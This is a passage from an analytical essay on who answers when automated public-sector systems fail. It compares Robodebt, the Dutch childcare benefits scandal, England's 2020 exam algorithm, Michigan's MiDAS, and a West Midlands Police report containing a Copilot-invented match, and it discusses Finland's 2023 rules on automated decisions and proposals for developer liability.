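The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It could compel them to answer questions, but a criminal court could not use those answers against them, and without their admissions the commission thought there was too little evidence to prove an offence. Bovens's definition of accountability includes both explanation and consequences, but a forum that forces people to explain themselves may have to give up the harshest penalty.

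The two commissions also expected different things of Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he should have noticed that the legal advice had changed. The anti-corruption commission replied that the proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, and that ministers had to rely on their departments. It accepted that a minister answers for a department's failings even without personal fault, but it was looking for dishonesty. That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it means that formal responsibility for a proposal to Cabinet had no consequences for anyone unless an investigator could show personal misconduct.

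Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that every investigation arising from the Royal Commission is complete. The government had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and checked afterwards whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which claims to check. The model was trained on claims that staff had already judged correct or incorrect, and it treated not being Dutch as a sign of risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official who then reviewed a claim received no explanation of its high risk score.

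The model selected people for scrutiny, but staff decisions and the law caused most of the harm. Officials could stop payments while they investigated, and could reclaim a whole year's benefit if a parent had not paid a small part of the childcare costs. Many families suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to all their clients as a group, without needing the model. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A named official responsible only for the risk model could have fixed the nationality problem without removing most of the debts.

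Warnings reached the authority well before then. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its lawyers, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman called for compensation the same year. Managers did not follow Palmen's advice, and Parliament did not see the memo until late 2020. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

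A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers in public in November 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the tax authority, ministers, Parliament and the courts. This was probably accurate, since each had contributed, but it did little to solve the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for a failure that many people caused.

Menno Snel, the junior minister in charge of the tax authority, resigned in December 2019. The whole cabinet followed on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Prime minister Mark Rutte's party won that election, and he led the next government. Lodewijk Asscher, who had been social affairs minister in an earlier cabinet, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party and did not return to Parliament. The collective resignation did not distinguish between ministers who had been close to the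 decisions and those who had not, and Rutte's career suffered much less than Snel's or Asscher's.

The consequences for officials are harder to find. The finance ministry reported its own tax authority to prosecutors in 2020 over possible discrimination and extortion. In January 2021 the prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation because they considered the failings a political matter rather than a criminal one. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state. The government does not appear to have published findings against individual officials of the kind published in Australia.

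### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep results broadly in line with earlier years. Teachers sent in a predicted grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's model did not use the predicted grades. It estimated how many of a school's students should get each grade, based on the school's past results and the students' earlier attainment, and assigned the grades in the order teachers had ranked the students.

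If the model predicted that 10% of a class of 20 would get an A, only the top two students got one, even if their teachers thought five deserved it. Students in very small classes kept the grades their teachers gave them, which tended to help private schools because they have more small classes.

When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' predictions. The algorithm's output became the published grade without anyone considering the individual student, and universities began turning people down the same morning.

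Ofqual could have refused to run the model, and Williamson could have changed his direction. The Commons Education Committee had questioned the system's fairness in July, and Scotland abandoned a similar approach two days before England's results. Williamson held out until 17 August, when students received the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's.

Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the permanent secretary of the Department for Education, would leave because Boris Johnson, the prime minister, wanted "fresh official leadership". Williamson kept his job for another year and received a knighthood in 2022. Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the algorithm had done what his government asked, which was to stop grades from rising.

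Collier came about as close as anyone in these cases to Copeland's named official. She held a senior post at the body that built the model, and everyone knew it beforehand. But she resigned before any forum had heard her account of the reversal. The Education Committee first questioned Ofqual about it on 2 September, a day after Slater left. In Bovens's terms, both suffered consequences without much accountability. The committee might have learned more about who had insisted on the model if it had questioned them while they were still in office.

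### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using a system called MiDAS, which checked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using. If a claimant did not reply within ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without staff reviewing the case. Much as Robodebt did, it also spread earnings evenly across a period in which the person might have worked for only a few weeks.

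The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest, and collected it from wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made alone and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%. Staff had played some part in another 31,206 cases, and about 44% of those findings were also wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap in error rates does not measure exactly what the staff contributed. Still, 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud findings, and further evidence that a human in the loop may not help much.

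The agency's managers chose to let the software decide alone and could have ended the practice at any time. They ended it in 2015, after nearly two years.

Most of the questioning took place in court. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that people could sue the state for damages for violating their constitutional rights. The state agreed to pay $20 million that autumn, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after the system started. In *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed part of a claim against individual agency officials to continue, without deciding whether any of them was liable.

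In January 2017, the state removed Sharon Moffett-Massey as head of the agency and gave her another role, which was the closest thing to a personal consequence for any official. No official appears to have faced criminal charges over the false findings. The lawsuits got money to some of the people harmed, as Copeland's insurance scheme was meant to do, but very slowly and at taxpayers' expense.

### West Midlands Police

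Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Clubs follow advice from a safety advisory group, which the city council runs and which relies heavily on the police. On 16 October, after a police briefing, the group advised Villa to give no tickets to the visiting supporters.

Eight days later, the false match appeared in a written report from the force. The group, under heavy public criticism, had asked for the report so that it could reconsider the ban, which stayed in place. According to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the report gave Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as a game against West Ham on 9 November 2023, which never took place. A member of the force told the inspectors that the match came from a search using Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it a hallucination,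 the usual term for something false that an AI system makes up.

So the briefing the group first acted on did not mention the invented match. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, assumed that the commanders had the report's errors in mind when they made their recommendation. But if the search took place after 16 October, they cannot have had the invented match in mind.

Copilot may have mattered more in the force's claims about Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. The force had originally planned for away supporters to attend, and changed its mind mainly because of violence around that match. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also originated from a Copilot query. Several claims were badly wrong. The force reported that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a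 river, but Dutch police described an incident in which others threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal. The force also reported that 5,000 officers had been on duty, but the Dutch police told inspectors they had used 1,200.

Many people could have caught the West Ham error with a quick search for the football result. The force had a clear chain of command for the match, with a gold commander for strategy, a silver commander for tactics and a bronze commander for intelligence. But the silver commander wrote the report, with approval from the most senior level of the force. The intelligence commander took no part in preparing it, and some of its contents never went through the force's intelligence unit. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case, which suggests that officers did not check the claims partly because the claims supported what they already believed. He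 found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told both the inspectors and the committee that the force had not used AI. He then corrected this, and said in a letter quoted by The Spectator Australia that his staff had told him the match came from a Google search and he had honestly believed them. Even if that is true, he had given Parliament a false answer about how his force produced a document he was defending. A senior official who answers for a system needs to know when staff are using it, even if they use it as casually as a search engine.

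On 14 January 2026 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs she had lost confidence in Guildford. Black Country Radio reports that only the elected police and crime commissioner could dismiss him. He stepped down that month, with a payment of £57,800 according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026).

After his departure, the IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, announced in August that it was investigating Guildford, another senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The other senior officer allegedly failed to ensure that the report was accurate, and Guildford allegedly failed to scrutinise it. The investigation may not lead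 to disciplinary proceedings. The IOPC also says the report of 24 October underpinned the ban, which is hard to reconcile with Cooke's dates unless the IOPC means the decision to keep the ban in place.

### Who bore the consequences, and when

The table shows the time from when each system or decision took effect, or was approved, to the first public finding against a senior person or the first senior departure.

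| Case | Formally responsible beforehand | What happened to them and others | Time to first senior consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ministers and the secretaries of two departments | Public findings against ministers, two former secretaries and two other former officials; sanctions for serving staff; no prosecutions | Over eight years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Ministers, especially the junior minister for finance | One junior minister resigned, then the whole cabinet | About six years |
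| England's exam grades | Ofqual's chief regulator and the education secretary | The chief regulator and the permanent secretary left; the minister stayed for a year | 12 days |
| Michigan's MiDAS | The head of the agency | The head moved to another role; the state paid damages | Just over three years |
| West Midlands Police | The chief constable and the match commanders | The chief constable left; he and four others are under investigation | Three months |

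Somebody senior was formally responsible in every case, but in most cases no senior person had the job of finding out whether the particular system worked. Pratt's signature covered Robodebt along with dozens of other proposals. Ofqual's chief regulator did have that job, but Williamson had already decided what the model should achieve.

What happened to senior officials depended only loosely on whether they had chosen the action. Williamson set the aim for the exam grades and kept his job, while Slater, who ran the department under him, lost his. Snel inherited a benefits policy that was years old. In Australia, the two secretaries had left before the findings against them, so the public service could punish only those who had stayed. The police watchdog's approach is the fairest so far because it is examining each person's part, from the computer search to the final approval. Bovens thought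 this strategy the most morally adequate. It is also slow, and ten months after the match it had produced allegations but no findings.

How quickly senior officials faced consequences depended much more on how visible the failure was than on how many people it harmed. Hundreds of thousands of students learned their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their friends'. The football ban affected far fewer people, but it was national news within hours. Robodebt's letters arrived one at a time, and each told the recipient that they had probably done something wrong. Someone who receives such a letter may well assume that the mistake is theirs. Senior officials in benefits agencies can therefore expect consequences to come late, often after they have moved on, so their incentive to be careful is weak.

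Officials also seem to face more risk from misleading a forum than from running a bad system. The only two findings of corruption over Robodebt concerned what Withnell and Wilson had told other officials and the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission agreed that there had been serious maladministration, but did not consider maladministration alone to be corrupt. Guildford's position became much harder after he gave MPs a wrong answer about AI. Investigators can show that a statement was false by comparing it with an email, but to find an official careless they have to decide what a reasonable official would have done. An official who expected this would be careful about what they told investigators, but would have less reason to measure how often the system was wrong.

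### What five failures cannot show

These cases are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show whether making a senior person responsible prevents failures. Suppose 200 systems have a named official and four of them fail, while 50 systems have none and three of them fail. The failure rate is 2% with a named official and 6% without, but someone who studied only the seven failures would see more systems with an official than without and reach the wrong conclusion.

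The cases also leave out officials who did the job well. If a director had insisted on checking for duplicated wages, or had cancelled a scheme after seeing the legal advice, an inquiry would have had nothing to investigate. Failures that nobody noticed are missing too, and these probably had no consequences for the officials responsible. The penalties in the table are therefore probably heavier than those for a typical failure, though several were light.

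The cases also cannot show how much these events changed other officials' behaviour. De Brouwer believes that the Royal Commission and the knowledge that public servants are accountable have improved conduct across the Australian public service, but he offered no measurement. He also warned against letting Robodebt freeze innovation. To test either effect, researchers would have to follow every system that a group of agencies considered in a given year, including those that worked and those that a senior official rejected.

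## Whether one person should answer, and with what consequences

Better rules might tie the consequences for senior officials more closely to what each of them did. But the uneven record might also be a reason to hold the public body or the software's developer responsible instead of a single official.

### Why one person and not several

The woman whose benefit stopped deserves an explanation as well as her money, and a person has to give it. Unless that is somebody's job, she is likely to hear from a press officer or a lawyer who had nothing to do with the score. A named official can tell her why the agency approved the score, and a committee can question that official further if the first answer is evasive.

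The problem of many hands also weakens everyone's reasons to be careful. In the earlier model, the study cost the official 3 and, with a penalty of 40, reduced the expected penalty by 6. If ten officials split the same penalty equally, each faces a penalty of only 4, and the study reduces each one's expected penalty by 0.6, so none of them would do it at a cost of 3.

An agency could avoid this by making each official accountable for everything, as British financial regulators do when two managers share a role. Each then saves 6 if somebody does the study, but would prefer somebody else to do it. This is the volunteer's dilemma. If the officials cannot confer, each is indifferent between doing the study and waiting when there is a 50% chance that nobody else will do it, because waiting then carries an expected loss of 3, the same as doing the study. With two officials, each skips the study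 half the time, so both skip it 25% of the time. With ten, each skips it about 92.6% of the time, and there is a 46% chance that nobody does it. Real colleagues can confer, and naming one of them settles in advance who does the work.

Seniority matters because accountability is more useful when it falls on somebody with the power to respond. A caseworker who distrusts an algorithm's score can ignore it in one case, if the rules allow, but a director can switch the algorithm off for everyone, pay for a study or withhold money from the supplier.

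### Answering for what nobody could foresee

It seems unfair to blame people for events they could neither foresee nor control. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would make such events common. Normally, a machine's operator answers for what it does, because the operator knows how it behaves and decides how to use it. If the machine is defective, the manufacturer answers. But a machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither of them can predict, even in principle. Neither then has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and there is nobody else to hold responsible. Matthias thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

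The argument applies better to an AI agent that chooses its own steps than to a model that learns from past cases. It doesn't apply to an income ceiling or to Robodebt's division by 26, because anyone could have worked out beforehand what those rules would do.

Even for those systems, a director can still answer for the expected number of errors. A director who tested the tool in the fraud example would have known that it would flag about 5% of honest claimants, or 4,950 people, even though nobody could have predicted that it would flag this particular woman. A transport minister who raises a speed limit likewise has to justify the expected number of additional deaths, without being able to name the people who will die.

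An agency also makes a choice when it uses an unpredictable machine. English law makes the keeper of a tiger pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper locked the cage carefully. Matthias could answer that this rule settles who should pay but not who deserves blame, and that a keeper whose tiger escapes in an earthquake has done nothing wrong. That seems right, but the agency can pay the woman whether or not anybody deserves blame.

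The remaining gap consists of failures that no reasonable test would have revealed. For example, a supplier might update the model the night after the agency finishes testing it, and the new version might treat a rare kind of claim differently. The director could not have foreseen that particular change, but could explain why the contract allowed unannounced updates and how long the agency took to notice. For most public systems, the gap is therefore much narrower than Matthias's argument suggests. AI agents may widen it again because they can combine permitted steps in ways that nobody thought to test.

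### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens replied to Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly bear responsibility for what autonomous weapons did. They proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility beforehand, even if nothing except that agreement connected the person to the harm. They called this "blank check" responsibility. The person receives the prestige of high office and in exchange risks blame for what a machine does.

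A named official who agreed in advance to take the blame would be to blame for the stopped payment however carefully the agency had tested the score. It would be certain who was to blame, and no inquiry would have to establish who did what. But agreeing to take the blame does not make somebody blameworthy. If a director promised to take the blame for any theft in the office and a clerk then stole the petty cash, the clerk would still be to blame for the theft. The official's promise might even make the minister and the supplier careless, because they would know that somebody else had already agreed to take the blame.

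Champagne and Tonkens can reply that people in public life have always been blamed partly because of the office they hold, and that nobody has to accept an office. This is a reasonable defence of resignation, which takes away a position the person had no right to keep, but a poor defence of a fine or a prison sentence. It also assumes that the person freely accepted the blame along with the role, whereas an Australian agency can add the role of accountable official to somebody's existing job.

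Maximilian Kiener's *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) rejects the blank cheque but keeps the idea that a person can take on responsibility by declaring it, much as people give consent. The person becomes answerable, which means they owe an explanation to the people harmed but are not liable to blame or punishment for harm they did not cause. They can take on this responsibility even after the harm has happened, so a director who inherits a faulty score can answer for it without claiming to have chosen it.

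Answerability alone may be too weak. An official could explain sincerely, apologise and carry on, whereas Bovens's definition of accountability requires at least the possibility of consequences. The solution is to require the director to explain everything the system did, but to penalise them only for their own conduct, which includes giving a misleading explanation. A director surprised by the overnight update might face no penalty, while one who had ignored bad test results would. If several systems failed and every director had acted properly, the forum should suspect that the required tests were not strict enough.

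### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people in automated systems can similarly protect the technology. When something goes wrong, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputations of the system and the organisation behind it.

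One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators reasonably took this to mean the valve was shut. Many accounts blamed the operators, although somebody else had decided what the light would show.

Something similar arguably happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors chose not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone and bore some of the blame, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while a computer drove.

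In a benefits agency, the caseworker is the obvious person to take the blame for failures they had little control over, and Italy's article 14 comes close to making this the law. Naming a senior official partly remedies this, because questions then go to someone who approved the score rather than someone who had five minutes to look at it.

But naming a senior person can also move the problem upwards, because a director may have little real choice either. If a director who refused would be replaced by one who agreed, the director takes blame for the minister and the supplier, just as the caseworker would have taken it for the director. England's exams regulator was close to this position when it built a model to meet a minister's aim.

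The director is still better placed than the caseworker, because the director learns of the responsibility before any harm occurs and has time to demand money for testing or ask the minister for a written direction. A caseworker may learn only during a disciplinary interview that the decision was supposedly theirs.

Outsiders could check whether named officials have real power by counting how often they delay, change or stop systems. If a government had 200 such officials and none had stopped a system in three years, their power would be in doubt, because it is unlikely that every system was good.

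### Finland's law

Finnish law gives civil servants unusually strong personal responsibility. Hirvonen (2023), in *Just accountability structures*, explains that section 118 of the constitution makes them responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions. Anyone who suffers a loss or a violation of their rights through an official's unlawful act can request that the official be punished and can seek damages from the official or the public body. In practice, the ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice, who oversee the legality of government, often address the public body rather than an individual civil servant.

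Section 118 presupposes that an official acted, but it may be hard to identify one when software decides a case alone. The ombudsman investigated errors in automated taxation that had affected thousands of taxpayers. Both the ombudsman's office and Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee questioned how automated decisions could comply with the constitution if no identifiable official answered for them.

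Finland responded with a law that permits automation on conditions and provides for identifying the people responsible. The stated purpose of the Government's bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, is to make automated decisions possible in public administration, with the national legal basis that EU data protection law requires.

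The two main laws that resulted, both published in Suomen säädöskokoelma, Finland's statute book, have been in force since 1 May 2023. *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023) amends the Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may let software decide a case without human approval only if the case needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The person affected must be able to have the decision reviewed free of charge, and software may not decide that review. The authority need not offer this review if the decision simply grants a request that concerns nobody else.

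*Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023) amends the Information Management Act and requires an authority to document how it divides the work among the people responsible.

| Role | What the person does | Whether the authority must publish the name |
|---|---|---|
| Approver of the rules | Checks that the documented rules for deciding cases are lawful | No specific duty |
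| Head of quality assurance | Answers for checks that the system matches those rules, before launch and after changes | No specific duty |
| Head of quality control and errors | Answers for monitoring decisions and handling errors | No specific duty |
| Maker of the deployment decision | Decides that the system can go into use | Yes, in the published decision |

The authority must also be able to show, for at least five years, which rules decided a particular case and where a person took part. If it finds an error that could affect decisions, it must act without delay and record the error, its effects and the correction. Another section requires technical measures to keep the data accurate and up to date. If a Finnish agency counted a claimant's wages twice, the claimant could cite that section, and the agency should know whose job it was to deal with the mistake.

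Hirvonen, whose analysis mainly covered the bill, reports that Parliament passed the duties in slightly less detail than the government had proposed. The enacted text does not require any of these people to be senior.

KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) is the deployment decision for a system that issues statements about jobseekers, which a benefits institution or an unemployment fund then uses to decide on each person's benefit. Department director Jaakko Westerlund approved the deployment on the proposal of Matias Vainio, a head of unit. Under section 118, an official who presents a matter for decision shares responsibility for it unless they record a dissent, so a doubtful subordinate has a reason to object in writing. The document confirms that the centre appointed people to handle quality and errors, but does not name them.

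A jobseeker can therefore learn which director approved the system, but only by looking up the deployment decision. Ordinary Finnish decisions must name somebody who can provide further information, but the 2023 law exempts automated ones, so the letter need not name anyone. Automated decisions must instead disclose that a computer made them and where to find the deployment decision. The jobseeker cannot appeal against the deployment decision, or directly against the statement, but can ask the employment authority to reconsider the statement, or can appeal against the benefit decision that relies on it.

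Traficom's *Automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönottopäätös* covers the transport agency's vehicle tax system, which had been running since 2004. A department head signed it on 22 October 2024, shortly before the transition period for existing systems ended. This is close to Kiener's idea, since an official took responsibility for a system already in use. But the signature may mean less because refusing approval would have been awkward after the agency had used the software to collect a national tax for twenty years.

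The other, PRH's *Päätös automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotosta* (2025), allows Finland's patent and registration office to fine companies automatically if they ignore a request to register an address. The director's electronic signature is dated the day of the launch. The substantive discussion may well have taken place earlier, but a signature on launch day is not good evidence that the director had a real chance to say no.

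The document is better on the limits of automation. PRH left sole traders out of the system because some have a protected address for their safety, and an official has to check for that. A person also decides the case when a company sends in an explanation.

The main weakness of the Finnish law is its scope. It permits automatic decisions only under rules that a person wrote beforehand, which appears to exclude scores from a model trained on old cases. KEHA Centre uses only rule-based logic for its statements, and Traficom does not use learning AI for automated decisions. Finland has avoided much of Matthias's gap by not letting the learning systems that cause it decide cases alone.

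Learned scores can still influence people who decide. PRH explains that if software drafts a decision and an officer checks and finalises it, the law does not count this as automated decision-making. The same would presumably apply to a caseworker who stopped a payment because of a learned score. The 2023 rules would not require a director to approve the score, and the person answerable under section 118 would be the caseworker, who is also the person most likely to be blamed for failures of a system they have little control over.

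### Punishment and the reporting of errors

Hirvonen is mainly concerned that threatening officials with punishment may make automated systems less safe. The argument comes from research on accidents in fields such as aviation, medicine and the railways. In a study of British train companies by Jeffcott and colleagues, a culture of blame made front-line staff reluctant to report incidents to their superiors. Bryan Liang argued that doctors would not discuss medical errors openly as long as admitting one was likely to bring a lawsuit. Sidney Dekker, a leading safety researcher, adds that trials tend to reduce an accident with many causes to the fault of one or a few people. The organisation can then replace those people without addressing the other causes.

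A small extension of the earlier model shows why heavier penalties don't solve this. Suppose a director discovers, months after launch, that the score counts some wages twice. The penalty is 40 whoever reveals the error, and there is a 25% chance that somebody else will. The director's expected penalty is therefore 40 for reporting the error and 10 for keeping quiet. Doubling the penalty raises these figures to 80 and 20, so the director has even more to gain from silence. More auditors would help the claimants, but the director would still prefer silence unless discovery was certain.

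Whether the director has reason to report an error depends on the difference between the two penalties. If the penalty were only 5 for a reported error and still 40 for a concealed one if discovered, reporting would be better for the director than silence, which carries an expected penalty of 10. Reporting would also be better if the penalty for the error stayed at 40 and concealment added more than 120, because a 25% chance of a penalty above 160 is worse than a certain penalty of 40.

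Aviation uses the first method. Hirvonen describes a 2014 EU regulation on reporting incidents in civil aviation, which adopts what safety researchers call a "just culture". Staff should not suffer because of information they report, unless they committed wilful misconduct, or seriously disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional responsibility.

Hirvonen concludes that this model is compatible with Finland's tradition of personal responsibility, as long as only the more serious acts lead to criminal liability. Lawmakers could adjust that threshold. A just culture also needs clear duties, which the 2023 law provides and which protect officials from being blamed for somebody else's job.

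The reconciliation works in principle, but Finland has more to do. Its Criminal Code covers negligent as well as deliberate breaches of official duty, unless the breach is minor overall, which sets a lower bar for liability than in aviation. The 2023 law also extends officials' criminal liability to public employees who are not civil servants when they carry out duties under it, although they cannot lose their post as a criminal penalty. The law requires the authority to record errors but gives no special protection to the person who reports one, so the head of quality control could be prosecuted using their own records. Hirvonen points out that such cases would be hard to prove when many people built the system, so personal liability may remain mostly symbolic. That might reassure staff, although officials can still fear prosecution even if they have never seen one.

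The lessons of aviation are less certain to apply to directors. Much of this research concerns front-line staff, who see faults first and have little power to fix them. Pilots also risk their own lives if they ignore a fault, while a benefits director would still be paid, so removing the threat of penalties takes away more of a director's reason to be careful.

Leniency could also remove the incentive to test. The official in the earlier model studies the system only if the expected penalty for failure exceeds 20. An official who planned to report any failure promptly, and so expected a penalty of only 5, would launch without a study. The protection should therefore cover the error and the report, but not the decision to skip the study. The exception in aviation could achieve this, since starting to score 100,000 people without measuring the score's mistakes looks like serious disregard of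 an obvious risk.

A director who tested the score properly and reported the duplicated wages at once should have to explain what happened, correct it and repay the people affected, but should have nothing put on their record. A director who skipped the tests should face discipline and probably lose responsibility for such systems. Prosecution makes sense for deliberate concealment, because an investigator then has a clear act to prove. Caseworkers should have broader protection than directors, because an agency loses more information when caseworkers keep quiet.

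Hirvonen is cautious about copying aviation too directly. Benefits decisions do not yet have a comparable system of safety regulation, and accountability in government also serves to make public power legitimate, a purpose it does not have in aviation. The errors differ too. Writing about the draft of the EU's AI Act, Hirvonen objected that its reporting rules focused on serious single incidents, while automated decisions may do a little harm to each of many people. Reports would also go mainly to supervisors, with no clear way for other public bodies to learn from them. One stopped payment would probably never count as a serious incident. An agency would do better to log every decision it reverses on appeal and share the patterns with other agencies.

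### The organisation and the developer

Hirvonen reports that Arjan Widlak, Marlies van Eck and Rik Peeters (2020) argue that public organisations should themselves be responsible for administrative decisions, without passing that responsibility on to individual civil servants.

They are clearly right about compensation. The agency still exists after its directors retire, and it can repay the woman before anyone establishes who was at fault. It can also change the software, which a former director cannot do. Punishing an organisation is less satisfactory. When one part of the state fines another, as the Dutch data protection authority did after the childcare benefits scandal, taxpayers bear the cost and no particular official has to change anything. A committee that wants an explanation still has to call a person. Making the organisation responsible for payment is therefore quite compatible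 with making one person responsible for explaining what happened.

Developers are harder to hold accountable because they can easily pass liability to those who deploy their systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, describes a remedy that the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed in September 2026. Everyone who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system would have a duty of due diligence, which would vary with their role and the seriousness of the risk. Such systems would also need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The supplier of the benefits score would then have to look for foreseeable problems itself, instead of leaving every test to the agency.

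Lawyers who have examined the existing law are less worried about gaps. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a statement on the private law of England and Wales. The group concluded that AI does not need a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). It also concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, according to *AI liability clarified?*. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that contracts will probably be the main way to allocate liability.

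The taskforce and the committee could both be right, because the taskforce was describing the law and the committee wanted to change it. But a contract is also a very effective way to pass on liability, especially when a large developer writes the terms and a small council has to accept them, so a law that relies on contracts works best for buyers who can negotiate.

The exemption for unforeseeable harm is fair up to a point, because the maker of a general-purpose model cannot test it for every benefits office in the world. But the reply to Matthias also applies to developers. Although they may be unable to foresee this woman's case, they can foresee that an update will change some answers, and they know about the update before anyone else.

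Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the committee in evidence published by UK Parliament that the starting point for applying existing liability laws is to treat AI like linear regression or any other statistical method. This makes sense for the claimant, who loses her rent money whichever method the agency uses. However, an agency can usually read the weights in a simple regression but often cannot examine a supplier's model, so equal treatment leaves the agency answering for things that only the supplier knows.

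The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, also lists liability and redress among ten gaps in the regulation of AI. The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November but had not appeared when campaigners wrote Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

The agency's own matching software counted the wages twice, so new duties on developers would not have helped. Those duties would have helped if an unannounced update from the supplier had caused the error, and the supplier might then have had to pay. A committee would still want to question the director about the contract.
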